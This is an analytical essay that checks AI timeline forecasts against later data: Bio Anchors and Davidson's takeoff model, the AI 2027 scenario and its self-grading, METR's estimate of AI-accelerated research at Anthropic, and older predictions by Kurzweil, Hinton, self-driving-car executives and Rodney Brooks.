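Bio Anchors first estimates how much computation a transformative system would need. Nobody knew the amount, so Cotra took several guesses from biology, which are the "anchors" in the name. Some start from the computing power of the human brain and differ in how far ahead the system has to learn to plan, from seconds to years. The largest counts the operations performed by all animal brains over the course of evolution. According to Epoch AI, Cotra spread 90% of her probability over these anchors and kept 10% for the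 possibility that all of them are much too low.

Forecasters had compared computers with brains before Cotra did. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) recounts that in 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec used the number of operations a brain performs per second to predict human-level AI by 2010, and that in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Cotra's main change was to estimate the computation needed to train such a system, which is far more than is needed to run one.

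In 2023 Tom Davidson, also of Open Philanthropy, added a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. His model moved the median about ten years earlier, to 2043. According to *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, he expected AI to take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them.

### Which inputs were wrong

John Crox checked Davidson's model in 2025, mostly using Epoch AI's measurements. Alexander applied the same check to Cotra's model in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). He found that both models were close on the growth of spending and the falling price of computation, but ignored the length of training runs and badly underestimated algorithmic progress. Cotra had assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year. The observed figure was about 200%, meaning that each year the same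 result took about a third as much computation as the year before.

Cotra took her figure mainly from one paper, by Hernandez and Brown. They had retrained six image-recognition systems from 2012 to 2019 and counted the operations each needed to match AlexNet, the leading system of 2012. The number fell 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months. Cotra chose a slower rate because she reasoned that researchers can work directly on a narrow, well-defined test, but not on a transformative system that doesn't exist yet. She also thought such a system might need separate advances in vision, language and movement. She wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any other main part of the model.

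Matching a 2012 system was also an easy target by 2019. Alexander cites later research showing that measured algorithmic progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks, because researchers have already found most of the savings on the easy ones. Measured progress in chess software also depends on the target. In a comment quoted in Alexander's earlier review, *Biological Anchors* (2022), the AI researcher Paul Christiano estimates that about 20 years of better software would have let a program win the 1995 computer championship with a fiftieth of the winner's computation, a gain of only about 22% a year. But if the target is 2015 playing strength, software looks far more important, because the old programs could hardly reach it on any hardware. The 200% figure is also an estimate, and algorithmic progress is much harder to measure than chips or spending.

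Epoch AI finds that developers have made their largest language-model training runs about 1.4 times as long each year since 2020. It expects this growth to stop around 2027, when runs reach about nine months, because longer runs are not worth the wait.

Cotra's spending forecasts look too high, though the growth they predicted was about right. She predicted that the most expensive training run would cost $20 million by the end of 2020, $80 million a year later and $1 billion by 2025. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?*, a 2023 review by someone who worked with the Forecasting Research Institute, gives costs of about $4.6 million for GPT-3 in 2020 and about $50 million for GPT-4 in 2022. However, Cotra had argued that unreleased models might cost two to eight times as much as public ones.

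Participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament forecast spending much less accurately than Cotra did. Using their inputs instead of hers moves her model's median from about 2050 to about 2090. The reviewer judged Cotra more accurate on spending and computing prices, but thought she had underestimated algorithmic progress, and suggested that efficiency would double every 1.3 to 2.3 years. Alexander reports a doubling about every seven and a half months. The reviewer's estimate was an average up to 2100, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable, but a careful check of this input in 2023 still produced an estimate well below the pace at the time.

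### How far the date moves

Suppose the requirement is exactly 10¹² times the computation behind GPT-3, which used about 10²³ operations. Alexander describes the gap as twelve orders of magnitude. If effective computation starts at GPT-3's level in 2020 and grows by a constant factor g each year, the time to close the gap is

years = 12 / log₁₀(g)

The assumed growth here is a factor of 2.4, because that gives a crossing in about 2052, close to Cotra's median. It is also close to the 2.5 in Davidson's original settings. The other rows correct one or more inputs.

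| Growth in effective computation | Factor per year | Years needed | Crossing date |
|---|---|---|---|
| As assumed | 2.4 | 32 | 2052 |
| With Hernandez and Brown's rate for algorithms | 3.1 | 24 | 2044 |
| With longer training runs only | 3.4 | 23 | 2043 |
| With observed algorithmic progress only | 5.5 | 16 | 2036 |
| With both observed algorithms and longer runs | 7.8 | 13 | 2033 |
| As observed, with every input corrected | 10.7 | 12 | 2032 |

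The full correction moves the date by 20 years with the requirement unchanged. Correcting algorithmic progress alone moves it by about 15 years, nearly half of which comes from Cotra's decision to use a slower rate than Hernandez and Brown had found. After algorithmic progress and training runs are corrected, correcting spending and prices moves the date by only about two years, which supports Alexander's view that Cotra was close on those.

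Alexander writes that Cotra and Davidson expected growth of 3.6 times a year. This looks like a slip, because he also gives 3.6 as the observed growth in computation before counting better algorithms. In the example, growth at that rate would put the crossing in about 2042, ten years before Cotra's median.

Assuming constant growth makes Cotra's forecast look somewhat less accurate than it was. She expected spending to rise steeply until 2025 and more slowly afterwards, levelling off at about 1% of the largest economy's output. The table compares her average growth over three decades with growth measured over about five years, when she also expected fast growth. The observed pace may not last. If training runs stop getting longer in 2027, the crossing comes less than a year later, but if total growth falls back to 2.4 that year, the crossing comes around 2040.

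The example also shows why it is useful to check a forecast's inputs. Someone who learned only that AI was progressing faster than Cotra expected could not tell whether she had underestimated spending, chips, algorithms or something else, or know which part of the next forecast to change. Researchers can compare the growth rates she assumed with new data every year, long before anyone knows whether transformative AI will arrive in 2032 or 2052.

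### The requirement

Nobody has been able to check the computation requirement, the input that gives the model its name. A commenter on the 2023 review called it "by far" the most important input and said that a more reasonable estimate would by itself move Cotra's median to about 2030. In the example, at the assumed growth rate, that shift would take a requirement about 160 million times lower. But the faster computation grows, the less the requirement matters. A tenfold change in the requirement moves the crossing by 2.6 years at the assumed growth rate, but by only about one year at the observed rate.

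When Crox put Epoch AI's growth figures into Davidson's model, the date for full automation of the economy moved from 2040 to late 2034. To get to about 2030, he also cut the requirement from 10³⁶ operations to 2 × 10³². He based that cut on his estimate that AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, a percentage he admitted was hard to ground in data. Alexander writes that putting Epoch AI's numbers into the model gave human-level AI in 2030, "which matches the current vibes", but a large part of the move to 2030 rests on Crox's new guess about the requirement.

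An auditor can more easily test whether the computation requirement is too low than whether it is too high. At the observed growth rate, developers had about 10²⁹ operations of effective computation, measured in 2020 terms, at the start of 2026. They had not built a transformative system, so requirements below that level look too low. Alexander makes a similar argument about planning. AI can already do most tasks that take a person a few seconds, so an anchor that assumes a few seconds of planning is enough must be wrong. High requirements are much harder to rule out, because AI would have to become transformative before developers reached them. This resembles censoring, except that the errors that made the forecast too early show up first.

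Cotra's averaging of the anchors is also disputed. Alexander defends it, arguing that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, and that keeping only the most plausible one, a human brain that plans over hours to days, barely changes the model's estimates. He allows that this may have been luck. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that averaging helps only if the method behind the estimates is sound, and that a method which produces a count of nematode brain activity is a reason to distrust the other anchors too. David Roodman, who reviewed an early draft in April 2020, also mainly criticized its "ecumenical" approach, according to *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*.

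The average agrees with the middle anchor, which shows that the nematodes had little effect on the date, so removing them would not have fixed the forecast. The critics are right that this agreement doesn't test either the average or the anchor.

### Too late or too early?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued in 2021 that Cotra's date was too late. He thought we could learn almost nothing from biological comparisons, and that researchers would probably find a new approach that needed much less computation. He objected that the assumed rate of algorithmic progress implied someone could match AlphaGo using 2006 techniques and a modest multiple of AlphaGo's computing power, which he thought absurd. He also found it suspicious that 2052 was about 30 years away, as Platt's Law would predict.

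Holden Karnofsky, then head of Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that the model didn't assume developers would use today's methods. He added that Cotra thought her median could be useful even if they took a very different path. Alexander's 2022 review adds that a new approach might need more computation, as deep learning had needed more than expected by Moravec, whose first date was too early.

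Alexander concluded in 2026 that the current approach had kept improving fairly predictably and that the new one Yudkowsky expected had not appeared, but he still thought Yudkowsky's argument for earlier dates was basically right. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* objects that there was a new approach of sorts, since developers learned to improve answers by letting models compute for longer before responding. Cotra's model counts only training computation, so a check of its inputs could miss this entirely. Alexander thinks the effect was probably too small to matter across twelve orders of magnitude. A commenter on the reply estimates it at about two years of progress, limited by how quickly the running costs exceed the cost of hiring a person.

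Other critics thought the model's dates might be too early. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the model amounted to assuming that chips would keep getting cheaper at the historical rate, known as Moore's Law, and that the dates would move later if they didn't. He added that the forecast of algorithmic progress rested on a single paper about image classifiers. Alexander thinks he was wrong about Moore's Law but right that one or two poorly supported numbers could determine the result.

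*A concern about the evolutionary anchor* suggests that Cotra's highest anchor is too low, because re-running evolution would mean simulating the animals' surroundings as well as their brains. A commenter replies that simple games might be enough. Cotra's model also treats computation as the main obstacle, although developers still have to find a way for a system to practise long, difficult tasks such as scientific research. Trent Kannegieter set out five separate arguments for later dates than those in Davidson's model, and published them with Davidson's encouragement.

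If these critics are right, the errors could partly cancel out, because underestimating the computation required makes the forecast too early and underestimating growth makes it too late. But at the observed growth rate, even a very large error in the requirement would not bring the date back to 2052. Alexander puts the evolution anchor at 10⁴⁵ operations, while others put it at 10⁴¹, and effective computation would reach even the higher figure in about 2041. The original date could hold only if growth slows or computation turns out not to be enough.

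Alexander describes Cotra's conclusion as twenty years too late, and *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* treats the forecast as simply wrong. Both compare her date with newer forecasts rather than with an event, so by the definition used for every other milestone here, there is no error to record yet. Cotra had moved her median to 2040 by 2022. In the simplified example, growth up to 2025 covered about five of the twelve orders of magnitude, so growth would have to average about 1.8 times a year from then on for the crossing still to come in 2052. That is well below even the rate Cotra assumed, but it could happen if investment in AI collapsed and algorithmic progress slowed with it.

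## AI 2027, a scenario graded by its authors

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, from unreliable AI assistants in 2025 to superintelligence at the end of 2027. Its five authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher; Eli Lifland, who had forecast in Steinhardt's contest; and Alexander, who has graded several of the forecasts described earlier. The scenario is easier to audit than Cotra's model, which produced a date that nobody can grade yet, because the authors described what they expected in each period of a few months.

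### What the authors predicted

AI 2027 predicted that in mid-2025 AI agents would be able to order a burrito or add up a budget spreadsheet but would struggle to attract users. Specialised coding agents would do better, making substantial changes to programs on their own. By late 2025 OpenBrain would have a model that was very good at helping with AI research, and a lead of three to nine months over its rivals. In early 2026 OpenBrain's algorithms would improve 50% faster than they would without AI, and late that year AI would begin to take some jobs, especially from junior programmers. The takeoff, from AI that automates all coding to superintelligence, would fill 2027.

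AI 2027 described the course its authors thought most likely, but their median dates were later. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 10% chance of happening before 2027, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and a smaller chance in each later year. Her most likely year is 2027, but her median falls in 2029, and she gives a 70% chance that the event happens after 2027. If 2027 passes without it, her forecast doesn't count as early in the sense used here, because her median date is still ahead.

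A forecaster should also expect events to happen more slowly than in a scenario built around her most likely year. If the scenario puts an event 21 months away and her median is 50 months away, she expects about 40% of the scenario's pace on average. Slower progress than in *AI 2027* therefore doesn't show that its authors' actual forecasts were too early.

### The pace multiplier

The authors grade their scenario with a single ratio:

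pace = scenario time needed for the observed progress ÷ real time elapsed

A pace of 1 means that AI is on the scenario's schedule, and 0.5 means that it is moving half as fast. For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. In the scenario, valuations reached $500 billion in June, two months later, but OpenAI reached that figure in October, after six months. The pace is therefore 2/6, or 0.33.

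That number depends heavily on when the grader checks. By December, with no new share sale, it would have fallen to 2/8, or 0.25. In September, with the valuation still at $300 billion, it would have been zero. OpenAI's business presumably grew throughout, but investors repriced it only occasionally.

Time horizons also rise in jumps. According to Understanding AI, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, could complete tasks that take a programmer 12 hours. That was twice the figure for the previous leader, released two months earlier. If a scenario has the time horizon doubling every four months, one such release adds four months of scenario time. Ten months into the scenario, those four months raise the pace by 0.4 at once.

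Benchmarks near their ceiling cause a different problem. Suppose a scenario has a score rising from 94% to 96% over a year, so that each percentage point counts for six months of progress. On a test of 500 problems, solving five more moves a model from 95% to 96%, which raises the pace after one year from 0.5 to 1. If the remaining problems are faulty and scores stay at 96%, the pace then falls every month, however much AI improves. The scenario also gives no date for a score of 97%, so the grader has to guess how the curve continues.

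### Two-thirds of the predicted pace

Lifland and Kokotajlo published the first full grading, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, in February 2026. They concluded that the quantitative measures had moved at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. Averaging within categories first, such as benchmarks or computing power, gave between 58% and 66%, while weighting each prediction equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which had mostly kept up with the scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo prefer the category figures because they are less sure about what a given amount of computing power can achieve than about how much companies will have.

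The biggest shortfall among the benchmarks was on SWE-bench Verified. AI 2027 predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%, about a fifth of the expected gain. The AI Digest respondents also overestimated the score on this benchmark. OpenAI's annualized revenue was higher than predicted, at about $20 billion rather than $18 billion.

The authors judged that most of their descriptive predictions held up. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, could book a trip but struggled to find users, much as AI 2027 had described. Anthropic's coding agent was bringing in more than $500 million a year by September. But the scenario was wrong to give OpenBrain a long lead, since the leading companies were at most about two months apart.

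Observer reviewed the scenario independently in April 2026 and reached a similar view of the agents. It judged that the scenario set the economic effects too late, because AI was already affecting entry-level work and the scenario had placed the disruption at the end of 2026. Its evidence includes an unemployment rate of 5.7% among recent US graduates in late 2025, against 4.4% overall. This is suggestive at best, since young workers can have trouble finding jobs for many other reasons.

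In July 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo added a note that preliminary analysis of newer data put the pace at about 75%. In August the AI Futures Project gave a range of 70–90%. The table stretches the scenario's takeoff to match each pace, counting from April 2025. The dates for 65% match those Lifland and Kokotajlo published, and the later rows use the same arithmetic.

| Grading | Pace | Takeoff begins | Takeoff ends |
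|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario as published | 100% | early 2027 | end of 2027 |
| February 2026 | 65% | late 2027 | mid-2029 |
| July 2026 | 75% | August 2027 | late 2028 |
| August 2026 | 70–90% | March to October 2027 | spring 2028 to early 2029 |

In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo adjusted the stretched dates because they expected growth in computing power and staff to slow. This moved their forecast for the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Their medians for full coding automation were later still, 2029 for Kokotajlo and the early 2030s for Lifland. That same month, Thomas Kwa of METR simplified the AI Futures model to eight parameters and got a date of about 2032 for 99% automation of AI research, according to METR's *Notes*.

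The multiplier is also an average since the start, so it changes slowly when progress speeds up or slows down. At 65% of the predicted pace, the nine months to December 2025 covered about 5.9 months of the scenario. The 15 months to July 2026 covered about 11.3 months, at 75%. The last six of those months therefore added about 5.4 months of the scenario, which is 90% of the predicted pace. Some of that gain may come from data about 2025 that arrived late, but progress in the first half of 2026 was probably close to the scenario's.

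### Five months ahead

On 10 November 2026 the project changed its forecasts sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that AI was now speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7, a level the scenario had placed five months later. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had implied a less than 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

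The figure comes from a METR report published on 5 November. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including the scores of unreleased models, and interviewing its staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI and called that number very uncertain too.

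Lifland and colleagues' figure of 1.7 is consistent with these two estimates if the 80% applies on a logarithmic scale, since 2^0.8 is 1.74. The same calculation gives about 1.2 at the low end of METR's range and 2.4 at the high end. At 1.2, the five-month lead would probably disappear.

The main public evidence is an index that Anthropic builds from its models' benchmark scores. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's finding that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. In informal polls, staff using Anthropic's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence. People seem to find it hard to judge how much AI helps them. In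 METR's May survey of AI users (METR, 2026), the median respondent said that AI had made their work three times as fast, but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable.

METR said the doubling might be an overestimate because the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and because Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. It might also be an underestimate if automating more of the research speeds up progress further.

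Fast progress may also have other explanations. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, but attributed it to a new kind of model, reasoning models, rather than to AI doing research. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that higher spending and other inputs seem to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. AI may still have contributed a lot, but these findings make the 80% harder to accept without seeing the evidence.

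Most of that evidence is secret. Anthropic had the right to redact the report and removed the majority of what METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details would help others go faster, but accepted that leaving them out makes METR's work harder to check. He agreed with many of the conclusions but thought it "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the research. METR's team disagreed about parts of the evidence, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, which also notes that METR takes no payment for its evaluations. Anthropic was preparing to go public that month and had some reason to want to look fast, although it also had reasons not to alarm people.

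The earlier gradings of 65% and 75% measure how much progress AI had made since April 2025, while the five-month lead in the November comparison measures how much AI was speeding up further progress. AI can be behind the scenario on the first measure and ahead on the second. The five-month lead therefore doesn't mean that AI in November 2026 could do what the authors had expected it to do by April 2027.

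The new estimate still moved the authors' forecasts a long way. In August Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would exist before 2029. The term means AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In November all the authors expected it in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down.

They reached that date in several ways. When they extended the recent trend in AI's research taste (its skill at choosing which experiments to run), they got July or September 2027. Extending workers' own estimates of how much AI helps them gave mid-2028. They also ran their full model, kept only the simulated futures in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November, and got a median of February 2027.

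February 2027 deserves less weight than the other dates. A model that gave the observed speed-up a probability of less than 4% was probably wrong about something, and the few simulations that pass the filter may match the November figure for the wrong reasons. The filter also treats 1.7 as a precise measurement, although METR's own range runs from a modest speed-up to a very large one. Lifland and colleagues found that the dates moved later when they also required a factor of 1.2 in May. They acknowledge possible modelling errors but think it very unlikely that any would overturn the main conclusions.

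Others were surprised too. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. If METR's central estimate is right, even people who follow AI research very closely expected the acceleration later than it came.

### Minutes or hours

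In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam thinks the scenario is far ahead of reality and the gap is growing. He uses data OpenAI and Google published in autumn 2026 on how often AI succeeds at tasks inside the two companies. At Google, AI succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about nine minutes. At OpenAI, the equivalent task length was 16 minutes, after Naam adjusted it upwards for faulty tools and ambiguous or impossible tasks.

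Estimates based on METR's time horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's, so they come to between six and nine hours. By this standard, the time horizons on the *AI 2027* curve are more than 100 times too long. A factor of 100 is about seven doublings, or a little over two years if the time horizon doubles every four months. Naam doesn't expect the gap to close with time, because OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the scenario's did.

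METR and the companies measure different things. METR uses self-contained tasks that a computer can mark, and measures each task's length by how long it takes a skilled programmer with no special knowledge of the project. METR knew that an expert on the project could be up to ten times as fast. The company figures cover jobs that researchers gave to AI, with unclear instructions and unwritten standards. Passing an automatic test is often not enough for such work. METR found that the people who maintain software projects would reject about half of the SWE-bench Verified fixes that had passed the benchmark's tests.

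The 80% threshold also makes a horizon measured on real work very sensitive to failures unrelated to task length. Suppose 15% of tasks fail because nobody explained them properly. AI then has to succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall, which it can do only on much shorter tasks. On the S-shaped curve that METR fits, the horizon shrinks by the same factor as when the threshold rises from 50% to 80%. If that factor is five, a horizon of five hours becomes one hour, even though AI is no less capable. Naam's adjustment should remove much of this effect from the OpenAI figure, so the effect can't account for most of the remaining gap, but his result depends on the adjustment being about right.

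Naam's comparison is a poor way to grade the forecast. The authors drew their curve on METR's scale and warned that real work might be different, as Naam acknowledges, so an auditor has to use that scale. By that measure, the forecast was at worst moderately too fast in 2025. But the scenario's events in 2027 depend on AI taking over AI research, and a researcher's actual workload is better evidence about that than a set of tidy programming tasks.

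Researchers probably give AI harder jobs as it improves, so the horizon measured from company data could rise slowly even while AI gets better quickly. An 80% horizon of a few minutes also doesn't contradict METR's estimate that progress has doubled. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI helps mainly as an assistant, and an assistant that often fails can still save a lot of time if somebody checks its work. METR's report also covers only Anthropic, while Naam used little or no data from Anthropic because the company has published less.

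### Grading one's own forecast

Lifland and Kokotajlo had an obvious interest in a good grade, but they disclosed enough for readers to check their grading. They published a spreadsheet with every quantitative prediction and its outcome, and reported the averages they decided not to use. Their headline figure of 65% was less flattering than the 75% or 84% they could have chosen. They also admitted that some of their descriptive predictions were easy because they were already true when the scenario came out.

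An outside grader would still have done several things differently. The clearest example is METR's 80% time horizon. The graph the authors published in 2025 contained an error that made its curve rise faster than their model implied. AI was progressing at 1.04 times the pace of the corrected curve, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the published one. The corrected curve is a better test of the model, but a grader with no stake in the result would normally use the published curve, because that is the forecast readers saw.

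How much AI speeds up research is more awkward to grade, because Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated both the prediction and the outcome. They graded it as behind pace, mostly because they had since lowered their estimate for early 2025, so their estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as the one they had originally given for the scenario's start. The revision may be honest, but nobody else can verify it, and an outside grader would either find an independent measurement or leave the item out. They also guess that no company had done a training run substantially larger than GPT-4.5's, but they are extremely uncertain, so "unresolved" would be a fairer verdict on that item.

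An outside grader would also fix the weights before seeing any results, because weighting by category instead of by single prediction changed the grade by up to 19 points. Anyone with a spreadsheet can try other weights, but most people will remember the headline grade.

Kokotajlo published an earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. It told a year-by-year story of AI up to 2026. He and his co-authors concede on the *AI 2027* website that it got many things wrong, but they call it surprisingly successful. They say he foresaw models that reason step by step, the use of more computation when models answer, sweeping export controls on AI chips, and training runs costing $100 million.

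Those are impressive predictions for 2021 and a good reason to take his later work seriously. But the list is a much weaker grading than the one for *AI 2027*, because it names the successes without counting the failures. A reader can't tell whether he was right about four things out of six or four out of 60. The story ends in 2026, so the dates for nearly all of its predictions have passed, and a grader could now check it sentence by sentence.

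## Predictions that came too early and who graded them

Volunteers checked the inventor Ray Kurzweil's predictions sentence by sentence and found that many of his dates were too early. Simon and Newell's prediction about chess was 30 years too early, and well-known people have since made similar errors about medicine, cars and office work. These cases are the main evidence against the claim that experts generally expect AI milestones later than they happen.

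### Kurzweil and his graders

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil predicted what the world would be like in 2009, 2019 and later years. He graded the 2009 predictions himself in *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010). He counted 147 and judged 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and three wrong. This gave him a success rate of 86%. The programmer Dan Luu notes that others often repeat this figure.

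Stuart Armstrong, who studied AI predictions at Oxford, organised an independent check, reported in *Assessing Kurzweil*. He split the 2009 predictions into 172 statements, and nine volunteers rated them on a five-point scale from true to false. A second group, on the volunteering site Youtopia, rated nearly all the same statements. Armstrong later ran a larger audit of the predictions for 2019, with 34 volunteers. The percentages for that audit come from Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*

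| Grading | Statements | Graders per statement | Judged correct | Judged false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, for 2009 | 147 | 1 | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong's volunteers, for 2009 | 172 | about 3 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers, for 2009 | 171 | about 1 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's volunteers, for 2019 | 105 | about 29 | 24% | 67% |

"Correct" includes Kurzweil's "essentially correct" and the volunteers' "weakly true", and "false" includes "weakly false". The volunteers gave Kurzweil two extra years, so a prediction for 2009 counted if it had come true by 2011.

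The graders of the 2019 predictions agreed with each other only moderately. The standard deviation of the ratings for each statement averaged 0.97, on a scale where 0 means everyone agreed and about 1.4 means the answers were spread evenly over the five options. The graders agreed unanimously on just five statements, all of which they marked false. Most of these were about virtual reality, such as the prediction that phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images projected into the eyes.

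Much of the gap between Kurzweil's grades and those of his graders comes from how they read the predictions. He predicted that computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery, and he counted phones in shirt pockets and iPods pinned to blouses as examples. He also predicted that most portable computers would lack keyboards, and he counted music players and cameras as portable computers. Armstrong told his volunteers to read each statement as someone in 1999 would have understood it, and not to give Kurzweil the benefit of the doubt. This is the fairer standard, because nobody in 1999 could have planned around the looser meanings.

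Some of Kurzweil's complaints are reasonable. Graders may not know which products are on sale, and he says critics marked his translating telephone as a failure although phone translation apps were available by December 2009. He also complains that critics single out his failures. One listed five false predictions and only three accurate ones.

The success rate also depends on how the grader splits the text into statements. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long trips, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong split this into two statements, and one volunteer marked the first false and the second true, though only trivially so. Splitting can also lower the score, because if three statements depend on a fourth that is false, one mistake counts four times. Kurzweil himself claimed 102 correct predictions out of 108 before later claiming 127 out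 of 147.

Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment". Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh reached a similar view in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014), after comparing his case with four others.

These audits detect forecasts that were too early much more easily than forecasts that were too late. If Kurzweil wrote that people would use a device in 2009 and they had already been using it since 2002, the statement still counts as true. This is roughly the reverse of the censoring problem in recent surveys. The audits therefore show that Kurzweil was early very often, but they don't show whether he was early on average.

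A commenter on the first audit, writing in about 2020, thought Kurzweil had overestimated how quickly hardware and biology would change but had been much more accurate about software. Speech recognition and machine translation had become good enough for ordinary conversation only in the previous few years, close to the date he gave.

### Hinton and the radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning (the method behind most current AI), told a conference that "people should stop training radiologists now". Data Skeptic quotes him more fully: he called it completely obvious that "in five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists", then added that it might be ten. His deadline was 2021 or, if it was ten years, November 2026, according to a commenter on the forum thread *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?* The economist Joshua Gans, who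 was there, recalls that Hinton spoke with extraordinary confidence and that neither of the prominent AI researchers on stage with him objected.

Gans separates Hinton's prediction from his advice, and the evidence on the advice is much clearer. The number of US radiologists rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, according to figures in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* reports that the Mayo Clinic's radiology staff had grown by 55% since 2016. If medical schools had followed Hinton's advice, the current shortage of radiologists would be worse.

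These figures don't show whether AI can read scans better than radiologists. Radiologists have other work, including image-guided procedures, so a hospital with a superhuman image reader could still need them. If AI makes scans cheaper to read, doctors may order more of them, and the number of radiologists could rise partly because the technology works.

The Ledger nevertheless marks Hinton's forecast as missed because AI had not displaced radiologists by about 2021. Hinton didn't literally predict that, but people understandably took him to mean it because he compared radiologists to a cartoon coyote that has already run off a cliff. A trainee doctor writing in The New Republic recalled him predicting that the job would be obsolete by the time of the article.

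Hinton later said that he had been talking only about image analysis and had spoken too broadly. He also conceded that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. An auditor should be wary of a forecaster who narrows a claim after the deadline, but in this case the narrower claim was also too early, by an unknown amount. The five-year version of the broader claim, that AI would replace radiologists, was at least five years too early. Radiologists have meanwhile adopted AI as an assistant, and Hinton now says, as quoted by The Decoder, that it makes them "a whole lot more efficient".

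### Driverless cars

The record on driverless cars is worse, and the deadlines are clearer. The roboticist Rodney Brooks keeps a chart of 20 predictions that major executives had made by 2017, 18 of them for 2025 or earlier. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) reports that none of the 18 came true by its date or has since. Kurzweil had predicted self-driving cars by 2009, and he named that prediction when Fortune (2017) asked him for one that had failed.

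Censoring can't explain these failures, since all 18 deadlines have passed. But the failures are not independent evidence, because the executives made their predictions during the same wave of enthusiasm. They also had products to sell. Brooks uses the chart to show how strong the hype was.

The outcome also depends on what "driverless" means. Brooks says that people in 2018 meant a car that needed no human control once given a destination, and that many had a family car in mind. Waymo, which grew out of Google, instead runs a taxi service. It operated in five US cities at the end of 2025, with about 1,800 cars by one estimate from that August. Nobody sits behind the wheel, but the cars can send requests for help to remote staff. When a power cut turned off traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, so many cars requested confirmation at once that the staff fell behind and stationary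 cars blocked junctions.

A grader who counts cars that get remote help as driverless would probably say that driverless taxis arrived some years after most of the executives' dates and are now spreading slowly. A stricter grader would say that they haven't arrived yet. The forecasts were too early by either standard, and slow adoption doesn't excuse them, because the cars weren't ready by the predicted dates.

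Even insiders can make this kind of error when predicting only a few months ahead. In October 2025 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, announced that the company's robotaxi fleet in Austin would grow to 500 cars by the end of the year. In November he spoke of doubling the fleet, which Brooks takes to mean about 60 cars. Musk also wanted to expand to six more cities by the end of 2025, but according to Brooks the service reached none of them.

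### Brooks's own predictions

Brooks has made dated predictions as well. On 1 January 2018 he published a list about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and space travel, and promised to grade it every year until 2050. Each prediction takes one or more of three forms:

- **NET** (no earlier than): the event will not happen before this year.
- **BY**: the event will happen by this year.
- **NIML** (not in my lifetime): the event will not happen before 2050.

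He never changes the original wording or dates. Each year he adds comments and, where he can, marks a prediction as accurate, too pessimistic or too optimistic. Readers can therefore check his grading, and he can't quietly drop his failures. He also tries to stick to subjects he knows. He nearly predicted that the price of Bitcoin would collapse, but left that out because he had no expertise in cryptocurrency.

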